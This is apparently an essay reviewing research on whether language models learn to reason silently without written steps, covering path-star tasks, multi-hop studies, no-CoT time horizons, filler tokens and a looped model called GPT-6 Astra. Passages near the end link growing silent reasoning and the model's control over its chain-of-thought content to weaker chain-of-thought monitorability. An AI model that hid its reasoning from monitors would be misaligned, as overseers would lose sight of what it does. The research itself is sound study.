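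The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, on up to 200,000 maps. All the models learned to reproduce the training routes perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, they chose the first station no better than chance, so with five lines they were right about 20% of the time. When the researchers gave the models a random first station, nearly all of them followed that line to its end, whether or not it led to the named terminus.

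When the training data reversed the route, so that the models wrote it from terminus to centre, they learned it easily. The network can therefore represent the backward search, and gradient descent can find it. In another version, the researchers made the cheat impossible by hiding the true preceding stations behind filler tokens. On some of the easier maps, a model then learned the whole route, starting with the stations nearest the terminus. On most maps it couldn't even fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that this remedy was inconsistent, but still counts it as evidence that the revealed answer causes the failure.

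*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the failure as too little gradient signal for the early decision. More exactly, the loss on the first station stays high throughout training, while the errors on the later stations vanish. The model could have learned from those later errors how to take a single step back along a line. Without them, it has to discover the entire search from the first station alone. Nagarajan and Bachmann prove that this can take exponential time if changing any one step makes the final answer useless. With ten candidate operations for each step and a line of six stations, a learner would have to try up to a million combinations, and only the right one would lower the loss.

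### Reasons that come after the conclusion

The cheat could also affect text that gives a conclusion before justifying it. Suppose a school solution ends with "3 × 4 = 12". To predict the 12, the model has to multiply or recall the product. But if the solution opens with "The answer is 12", the model can copy the 12 from there. The last line then gives it no practice in multiplication, even though multiplication would have been easiest to learn there.

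Nagarajan and Bachmann give the example of a novel that opens with a conflict, then tells the backstory, and finally uses the backstory to resolve the conflict. The novelist had to plan the backstory before writing the conflict. But by the time a model in training reaches the resolution, both are in its context, so it can learn to predict the resolution with simple deductions. The researchers conjecture that the model would then never learn to plan, and would write arbitrary conflicts with contrived endings. They didn't test this, and say it would be hard to test.

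I expect the effect to be weaker on real justifications than on the railway maps, because it is rarely possible to work out the reasons for a conclusion from the conclusion alone.

A model that has read "Drug X reduced relapse" still needs knowledge of medicine to predict sentences about how many patients dropped out or why the drug might work. There is also evidence that seeing the conclusion first can help learning. The student models in the distillation study learned more when the reasons came after the label than before it, and the chess models gained from seeing the final board first.

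### Memorized links that arrange themselves

The railway failure also depends on whether the map is given in each example or memorized. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to models that had to memorize one fixed map of up to 50,000 stations, instead of getting a new map in every example. The models learned every pair of neighbouring stations in both directions and practised the routes to some of the termini. They were then tested on the other termini, whose full routes had never appeared in training.

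The models now succeeded. In the strictest version, the researchers trained them on 75% of the lines to predict only the first station after the centre, the token they had predicted no better than chance in the original task. On the remaining lines, both transformers and Mamba predicted the first station with up to 100% accuracy, although the termini were as many as ten steps away.

A network represents each station by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The researchers found that stations on the same line had ended up with similar embeddings, even if they never appeared together in the data. The model could therefore pick the first station whose embedding was closest to that of the terminus, which takes one step. If the weights held a plain table of neighbours, the model would have to chain ten lookups, and learning to do that from the final answer alone should be as hopeless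 as before. When the researchers froze the embeddings, so that training couldn't rearrange them, the models failed.

This arrangement developed even when the models learned only the pairs of neighbours and never saw a route. On tiny maps, a plain table could fit the data after two training steps, while the arrangement took about a hundred. So a working shortcut was in place almost immediately, but training still went on to build something more useful. Noroozizadeh and colleagues rule out several obvious explanations, such as a lack of room for the table, but they can explain the effect only partly, and only for a much simpler network.

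This is the best counterexample to the pessimistic view, and it suits result-first text in one respect, since the premises for a headline are usually in the weights and not in the text. It is less clear whether it amounts to derivation. The answer follows from the separate facts, but the model doesn't pass through the intermediate stations when it predicts. Training had already combined the facts as it arranged the embeddings.

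Closeness is also a crude guide when links have different meanings. Adam's mentor may be equally close to her crush, her landlord and her dentist, so knowing that all three are nearby isn't enough to answer a question about one of them. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence so far comes from symbolic tasks and that results on silent reasoning in natural language have been mixed.

### What each extra hop costs

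Controlled studies of multi-hop questions use links with different meanings. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on invented facts about 500 people. The facts, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", used 20 kinds of relation. The training text also included questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", followed directly by the answer. The test questions combined the same facts in new ways.

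| Hops | Training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 100,000 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 94.6% |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 100% |

A model can learn silent derivation from questions and answers without written steps, but each extra hop multiplied the number of questions needed by about ten. With half as many relations and people, three hops needed only five times as many questions as two hops, and four hops needed twenty times as many. Even two million questions are only an eighth of the 16 million that the four-hop facts allow, so the model had learned to answer far more questions than it had seen.

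To find the cause, Yao and colleagues kept four hops but allowed only one kind of relation for each of the first two hops. The model then needed only the original 20,000 questions. It still had to combine the same number of facts, so the need for more questions comes mainly from the number of possible combinations of relations.

A likely reason is that a partial derivation helps very little on four-hop questions. In this dataset, each person links to 20 of the 100 people who could come next. On a two-hop question, a model that finds only the bridge entity can narrow the answer from 100 people to at most 20. A four-hop question is closer to parity, because finding the first bridge entity hardly narrows the answer when the three remaining hops can lead almost anywhere.

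If so, learning the short chains first should help, because the model can then add each new hop to a chain it has already learned. Yao and colleagues found that training on easier questions before harder ones greatly reduced the number of examples needed, though that number still grew with the number of hops. Mixing easy and hard questions helped only modestly. Web text is also mixed, not sorted by number of hops.

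The trained four-hop model retrieved the bridge entities one after another in successive layers, and replacing the activations at those points changed its answers, so this is real derivation by the standard of causal intervention. The derivation also uses up layers, and Yao and colleagues prove that the depth required for this kind of lookup grows with the number of hops.

### Facts that never took part in a question

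All the people in those test questions had also appeared in training questions. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test. Its 12-layer transformers learned separate facts about 1,000 entities, but the multi-step questions in training involved only 90% of the entities, and the test questions involved the other 10%. One set of models was trained on questions followed only by answers, and another on questions with the steps written out before the answers.

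On two-hop questions, the answer-only models scored 100% on familiar entities and 0% on unfamiliar ones. The models that wrote their steps scored 100% on both. Each hop has to find its fact in a later layer than the hop before it. A likely explanation is that the answer-only models had stored facts about the unfamiliar entities only in early layers, where a second hop can't reach them. Writing down the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first hop, starts a new forward pass, so the second hop can use the early layers again.

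The size of the difference depended on the task. When the models had to name which of three entities had the highest value of some attribute, those that answered directly got 91% right on unfamiliar entities, and those that wrote out steps got 96%. When they had to sort the three, direct answers were right 18% of the time, against 92% with written steps. Naming the highest is more like the majority vote, because knowing that one entity has a high value already makes it a good guess. For list intersection, where the model must find the one entity that meets several conditions, neither kind of model got more than 7% right on unfamiliar entities.

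The two-hop result is a problem for the argument from result-first text. Derivation would lower the loss most for a new drug or an obscure person, where recall fails because few pages mention them. But earlier training text will also seldom contain multi-step conclusions involving such a drug, so silent derivation is least likely to work there. A literature review in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) notes that models also struggle to combine two facts silently when the facts appear in different paragraphs of the training text.

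Silent reasoning can also appear very late in training. According to Noroozizadeh and colleagues, Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a transformer memorized individual facts long before it learned to combine them. This delayed generalization, called grokking, makes a failed experiment hard to interpret, because more training might have changed the result. However, Pengmei and colleagues trained for up to 200,000 steps, and their written-step models had learned the two-hop task within about 3,000.

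### Steps in order, numbers in a string

A model can also learn to derive the answers to some problems but use a shortcut on very similar ones. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on short chains of additions and subtractions, such as a = 5, b = a + 3, c = b + 4. The model had to give the value of the last variable immediately. Results wrapped round after 22, as hours do on a clock, so every number was a single token.

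When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, the model solved every problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although its training included none that long. The researchers replaced activations to trace each intermediate value from one step to the next. When they prevented each token from using information from the previous step, the model could no longer solve the problems.

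A model trained on problems with the equations shuffled instead learned to combine the numbers using the signs printed in front of them. That works for the example above, because 5 + 3 + 4 gives 12 in any order. It fails if the last equation is c = 20 − b, because the 5 and the 3 must then be subtracted, but no minus sign appears in front of them. The model's accuracy fell as the number of steps rose. The researchers report the same weakness in leading commercial models when they answer without written steps.

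According to the formula, the problems with a subtracted variable should still have pushed the model toward the correct method, since the shortcut got them wrong, but the push evidently wasn't enough. The model would have had to learn both to find the right order and to carry values through it, and neither skill is much use without the other. When the equations were already in order, the same network needed only the second skill and learned it. Ordinary prose seldom presents its premises in the order a reader needs them.

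### Training on the answer alone

The training signal discussed so far comes mainly from the loss on the answer, but a language model also learns to predict the text around it. In *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training*, Lin, Zhang and Xu (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 125 million parameters from scratch on reasoning problems. One group learned to predict every token of the facts, the question and the answer, while the other saw the same text but learned to predict only the answer.

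Answer-only training doesn't require a model to predict the facts in these problems, many of which are random, and it was more efficient at first. On PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false questions about invented facts, the answer-only models learned faster but stopped at about 80% accuracy, while models trained on all tokens eventually reached 100%. On one-step questions that hadn't appeared in training, the answer-only models scored about 70% and the others nearly 100%. Another version tested the models on familiar questions that now had the opposite answer because the facts had changed. The answer-only models did well on these early in training, then got worse as they began to memorize which answer went with which question. The models trained on all tokens stayed accurate for much longer.

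A smaller experiment tested whether a model would learn a shortcut or a method. The model trained on pairs of operations on a number, such as "add 5, then add 1", and never saw the operations singly. The researchers deliberately gave one pair, "subtract 2, then subtract 8", a wrong result in training, lowering the number by 6 instead of 10. They left the same pair in the opposite order out of training. A model that had learned the single operations would treat the wrong result as an exception and answer the reversed pair correctly. If the model hadn't learned them, the wrong result would distort its answer. In a setting where answer-only training led to the distorted answer, training on all tokens led to the correct one, and more reliably in deeper networks.

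Lin, Zhang and Xu think that the unpredictable tokens act as noise, which keeps the model from settling into a fragile solution. Another possibility is that learning to predict the facts builds representations of names and properties that the model can then use for reasoning. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. The advantage of training on all tokens was specific to reasoning trained from scratch. It was small or absent in text classification, and there was almost none when the researchers fine-tuned a model that had already been through next-token training.

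The loss on the conclusion can therefore be a poor measure of what a result-first page teaches. A model trained only on the answer can lower that loss with a shortcut and then stop learning, while in a model trained on the whole page, the rest of the text continues to change the weights. In these problems, though, the answer always came last, after the facts needed to derive it.

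## What current models can derive without writing steps

The strong form of the skeptical reply is that large language models derive almost nothing without writing steps. If training rewards only shortcuts, a model that must answer immediately should fail on any question that no shortcut can answer. The small transformers trained on invented facts did learn from answers alone to derive conclusions without writing steps, but those facts were far more regular than web text. Researchers have since tested commercial models by preventing them from writing steps. The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, make the strong form hard to defend.

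### The ceiling set by the layers

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that logic circuits from a class called TC⁰ can compute anything a transformer computes in one forward pass, provided the precision of the transformer's internal numbers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. These circuits may have more gates for longer inputs, but the longest chain of gates from input to output has a fixed maximum length, just as a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ circuits can't solve some problems that an ordinary computer solves quickly, such as finding the output of a logic circuit in which long chains of gates depend on one another. If they are right, no amount of training will let this kind of transformer solve such a problem at every length without writing steps.

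The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't establish how many steps a model with 100 layers can take on a question of thirty words. It also doesn't rule out every problem that looks sequential. Pan and colleagues list parity among the tasks that a fixed depth rules out, but TC⁰ circuits can compute parity by counting. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* presents the ceiling as a consequence of parallel computation, which makes training on trillions of words practical. Any other design that companies can train at that scale will probably have a similar ceiling.

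A model can run out of layers partway through a question. Pan and colleagues describe work by Biran and colleagues on two-hop questions, in which early layers identified the bridge entity and later layers used it to find the answer. Many wrong answers occurred because the model identified the bridge entity too late. When the researchers copied the late result back into an earlier layer and reran the remaining layers, some of these answers became correct. In those cases the weights contained both facts, but too few layers had remained to combine them.

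A looped transformer gets more steps from the same weights by passing its intermediate results through some of its layers again. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 steps in sequence. On the second run, the model can look up another fact in its early layers, which is probably what the answer-only models that failed on unfamiliar entities needed.

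Astra may work partly this way. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that OpenAI uses looping in part of the model, and that OpenAI researchers said they had limited its extent. Raschka says OpenAI has not officially confirmed the design. He quotes the company's chief scientist as saying the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks some looping is highly likely, but credits most of Astra's success to better training methods and data.

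### How long a problem can be

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff extended Ryan Greenblatt's research on how much models can do with no chain of thought ("no-CoT"). They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks that included mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Prompts and output formats kept the models from writing steps before the answer.

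The study compares a model's success with the time a person needs for the same question. Some benchmarks came with human times, and the researchers timed people on others in small trials. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times. They then fitted a curve, which can be written as

p(t) = 1/[1 + (t/h)^b]

where t is the human time, p(t) is the model's success rate, and b sets how quickly success falls on longer questions. The time horizon h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

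GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Across models since 2019, the horizon doubled every 373 days (interval 167 to 691). An earlier study of software tasks, which let models write out their reasoning, found a doubling time of 182 days. According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most later progress came from written reasoning.

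A second measure uses the length of a model's written reasoning instead of how long humans take. For each question, the researchers took the shortest successful chain of thought from eight attempts by o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. Without writing steps, GPT-5.5 could answer about half of the questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens of reasoning. This horizon doubled every 437 days (interval 341 to 571). Written reasoning contains much repetition, so 1,500 tokens may represent only a short derivation.

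These figures measure recall as well as derivation, which can make them too high. Some of the questions ask for facts, and a fact that takes a person minutes to remember may take a model one lookup. The figures can also be too low, because models that normally reason in writing may underperform when forced to answer at once. Ward and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports a rerun of 37 of the benchmarks on the newer model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of them.

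| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chained lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2, puzzles about abstract patterns | 1 | 55 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, an arithmetic grid puzzle | 3 | 15 |

Astra remained weak on sudoku and KenKen, where each number a solver fills in may depend on many earlier ones. One would expect this from a limit on sequential steps. In chess puzzles, a strong player often sees the right move at a glance, and a model may do the same, even though these puzzles also seem to require calculating several moves ahead.

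It is much harder to give Astra a single time horizon. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* explains that the model scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, so those benchmarks provide little information for fitting the curve. On the short-answer questions, the fit gives h = 2.5 hours and b = 0.28. Because b is so low, a tenfold increase in human time lowers success only from 50% to about 35%. The curve reaches 80% success at a human time of one minute. Human time is therefore a poor predictor of which questions Astra can answer.

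To get a more useful figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The horizon then fell to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gave a horizon of 9 minutes. Their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes. In the comments, one reader objected that the data gave no reason to expect total failure on tasks of two to four hours, and preferred to conclude that Astra has no well-defined horizon. The objection seems right, because the median estimate ranges from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours when only the number and length of the imaginary tasks change.

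The estimates for mathematics alone are steadier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the UK AI Security Institute estimated Astra's horizon on mathematics problems without written steps at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rerun's estimate for competition mathematics was 24 minutes, with an interval from 17 to 41, though the two tests may share some problems.

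### What meaningless extra tokens add

Putting filler tokens between the question and the answer gives a model more computation without letting it write steps. In the Astra rerun, the researchers followed each question with the numbers from 1 to N, which contain no information about the problem. With no filler, Astra solved 77.1% of the competition mathematics problems. Ten filler tokens raised this by 2.1 percentage points, 100 raised it by 9.5, and 500 raised it by 12.4 (interval 10.0 to 14.6). Another 500 brought no further gain.

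Filler tokens only let the model do more work in parallel, such as testing several candidate answers at once or storing partial results at different positions. Unlike written steps, they don't let it take more steps in sequence, because a layer at each filler position can read only what lower layers have computed at earlier positions. Every path from the question to the answer therefore passes through the same limited number of layers.

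The gain is evidence against pure recall on these problems. If the model had stored the answers, a list of numbers would barely help it find them. The comparison between 10 and 500 tokens also rules out the possibility that Astra was just responding to a different prompt, since both prompts contained a filler list. Still, these were quick experiments, and the effect varied. Accuracy on difficult science questions rose by 3.7 points with 500 filler tokens, while accuracy on a numerical benchmark about strategy fell by 14 points with 10 filler tokens.

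Ordinary text may contain its own filler. For example, an abstract might describe its methods and then continue, "In this randomised, placebo-controlled study, we found that drug X". These words add almost no information about the result, but at each one the model can process the premises it has already read. It can't do this for a headline at the top of a page, because no premises come before it.

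### Chains of natural facts

The time a person takes to solve a problem depends on recall, calculation and how slow people are at arithmetic. Multi-hop questions show more clearly how many steps a model can take in sequence.

Early results were discouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first hop, they tested whether this prompt strengthened the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder more than a prompt about someone else did. For the second, they tested whether strengthening that recall made the model use what it knew about his mother. Some types of question showed both hops in more than 80% of prompts, but on average the evidence for the second hop was only moderate. Larger models were better at the first hop but not the second.

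A model can also answer such questions correctly through a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which a model could guess for almost any question about an American film star. The paper therefore proposes leaving out questions whose subject and answer often appear together in training text, and questions a model can guess without knowing the subject.

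Pan and colleagues report that in related work, accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed direct shortcuts. They conclude that much of the apparent reasoning was illusory. Part of the drop may instead come from difficulty recalling the separate facts, because a person who rarely appears alongside the answer probably also appears less often in general. About a third of the accuracy remained, and correct answers to the questions without shortcuts were associated with a detectable representation of the bridge entity inside the network.

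Newer models have gone well beyond this. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Subramani describes testing Astra and Sol on 24 prompts. Most were multi-hop questions, and many were newly written to check his earlier suspicion that Astra's results in mathematics came from training on the test problems. Both models had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every response.

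Four of the questions form a graded series and differ only in how they describe a city. The city's international airport is named after an inventor, and each question asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in his surname.

| Description of the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
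| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

All four questions have the same answer, so a general preference for that element can't explain why Astra did so much better on the first than on the last. A web page is also unlikely to state the answer to such a question. The decline in performance also fits a model that works through the chain and sometimes runs out of steps.

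The results on the longer versions are uncertain. Few capitals have an airport named after an inventor, so Astra could have guessed the inventor without identifying the river or the city. Most surnames have between four and nine letters, so a blind guess could be right about one time in six, close to Astra's 20% on the hardest version. Repeating a question 50 times shows only how consistent the model is on that question, so the sample is still only 24 prompts. Subramani himself calls the study less systematic than the time-horizon studies.

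He roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when at least one fact is somewhat rare, while Sol could manage two or three. He thinks a person who knew the facts could answer the hardest non-puzzle questions in under two minutes, so Astra's half-hour horizon in mathematics doesn't mean it can silently follow any half-hour line of thought. Astra followed ten steps without an error on the chained-lookup benchmark, but that task probably repeats one simple operation, while the airport questions require geography, history, spelling and chemistry in turn.

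The strong skeptical prediction fails even for Sol, which answered the Belgrade question correctly in 6 of 20 attempts, but almost never when the question described the city indirectly. These tests don't rule out a weaker version, that a model able to derive an answer on request doesn't always do so when it would improve its predictions. Each test question names the chain of facts and tells the model to find its end. An abstract gives no such instructions, and the models in SciPredict often failed to use relevant facts that they could recall when asked.

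### Where the ability came from

Even if a model can derive a conclusion without writing steps, it may not have learned to do so from text that states the conclusion first. Pretraining, the stage of next-token prediction, also includes worked solutions, and a model could learn from these to carry out the steps internally. Companies then apply reinforcement learning, which may build or strengthen the ability.

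In his 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano distinguished between asking a model to predict how a news story turns out and asking it to predict what a person would write while thinking through the outcome step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, then much of the model's useful thinking comes from copying steps that people take. Christiano thought direct prediction had one advantage, which is that the model has absorbed a lot about news stories that people don't know. But he considered imitating human steps the most useful approach for most economically valuable work.

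The time horizons support him so far, since performance with written steps has improved about twice as fast as performance without them. This isn't quite the comparison he had in mind, because reinforcement learning now shapes the written steps, which may no longer resemble what a person would write. It also only compares how well the two methods work, so it doesn't explain how models learned to derive what they can without writing steps.

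Worked solutions are a plausible source of this ability because each written line depends on only a little of what precedes it, so a model can learn one operation at a time. Textbooks also skip different numbers of lines. One goes from 3x + 5 = 20 to 3x = 15 and then to x = 5, while another goes straight to x = 5. A network that has learned both operations can lower its loss on the second book by doing them in successive layers. This would let it move gradually from written steps to answers without steps, much as easier questions helped small models learn longer chains.

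Models can be trained to compress their reasoning to some extent. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes methods that replace a written chain of thought with much more compact internal states that remain useful for solving problems. In one method, COCONUT, the model reasons with continuous vectors instead of words, and a single vector can represent several lines of reasoning at once. But each vector takes another forward pass to compute, so the model gets sequential steps that it wouldn't have if it answered immediately. These methods also train for compression deliberately, which ordinary pretraining does not.

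The parity experiment is the obvious evidence against spontaneous compression, because models that had mastered the written method never learned to produce the answer without writing steps. But a small network has too few layers to process 50 bits in sequence, so it would have had to learn a different, parallel method. Compressing two or three steps of algebra may be much easier.

The evidence that reinforcement learning teaches models to derive conclusions without writing steps is indirect. OpenAI reports that Astra's control over the content of its chain of thought rose especially during reinforcement learning, and that this increase correlates with an increase in what the model can do without a chain of thought. The company is still investigating the cause. Later versions of a model tend to be better at many things, so the correlation doesn't show that reinforcement learning taught Astra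 this ability. Rewards for correct answers also strengthen only what a model already gets right some of the time, so something else has to produce the first successes.

Testing base models, which have only been pretrained, could show whether models need reinforcement learning to derive answers without writing steps. If a base model immediately answered new four-hop questions correctly, pretraining alone would be sufficient. GPT-2, the oldest model in the time-horizon study, had no reinforcement learning, but it provides little evidence about derivation. Going back seven doublings from GPT-5.5's three minutes gives a horizon of about 1.4 seconds in 2019, and people mostly rely on memory for questions they can answer that quickly.

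The closest evidence on recent base models comes from *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026). The post collects evidence that lower perplexity in a base model, meaning lower average prediction loss, correlates strongly with better performance by the finished model without a chain of thought. This favours pretraining as the source of the ability. But newer models usually combine lower perplexity with more layers and more reinforcement learning, so any of these could account for the correlation. The ability was also measured after later training, not in the base models themselves.

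Even if a base model clearly succeeded, this would not show that its ability came from result-first text, because the same web pages contain worked solutions. To separate their effects, researchers would have to train one base model without worked solutions and another without bare answers, then give both the same newly written questions.

Ward and colleagues had projected a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028, but Astra appears to have passed that on mathematics in 2026. Subramani suspects that this sudden improvement came from looping, which gives a model several chances to retrieve facts and passes back much more information than a single written token. He finds greater intelligence an unsatisfying explanation. His hop counts roughly doubled between Sol and Astra, as they might if the depth had doubled. If looping is the cause, earlier models had already learned many of the facts and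 operations they needed but had too few layers to combine them. Their architecture would then have limited them more than a lack of pressure in the training text. Testing this would require training a looped and an ordinary model on the same data.
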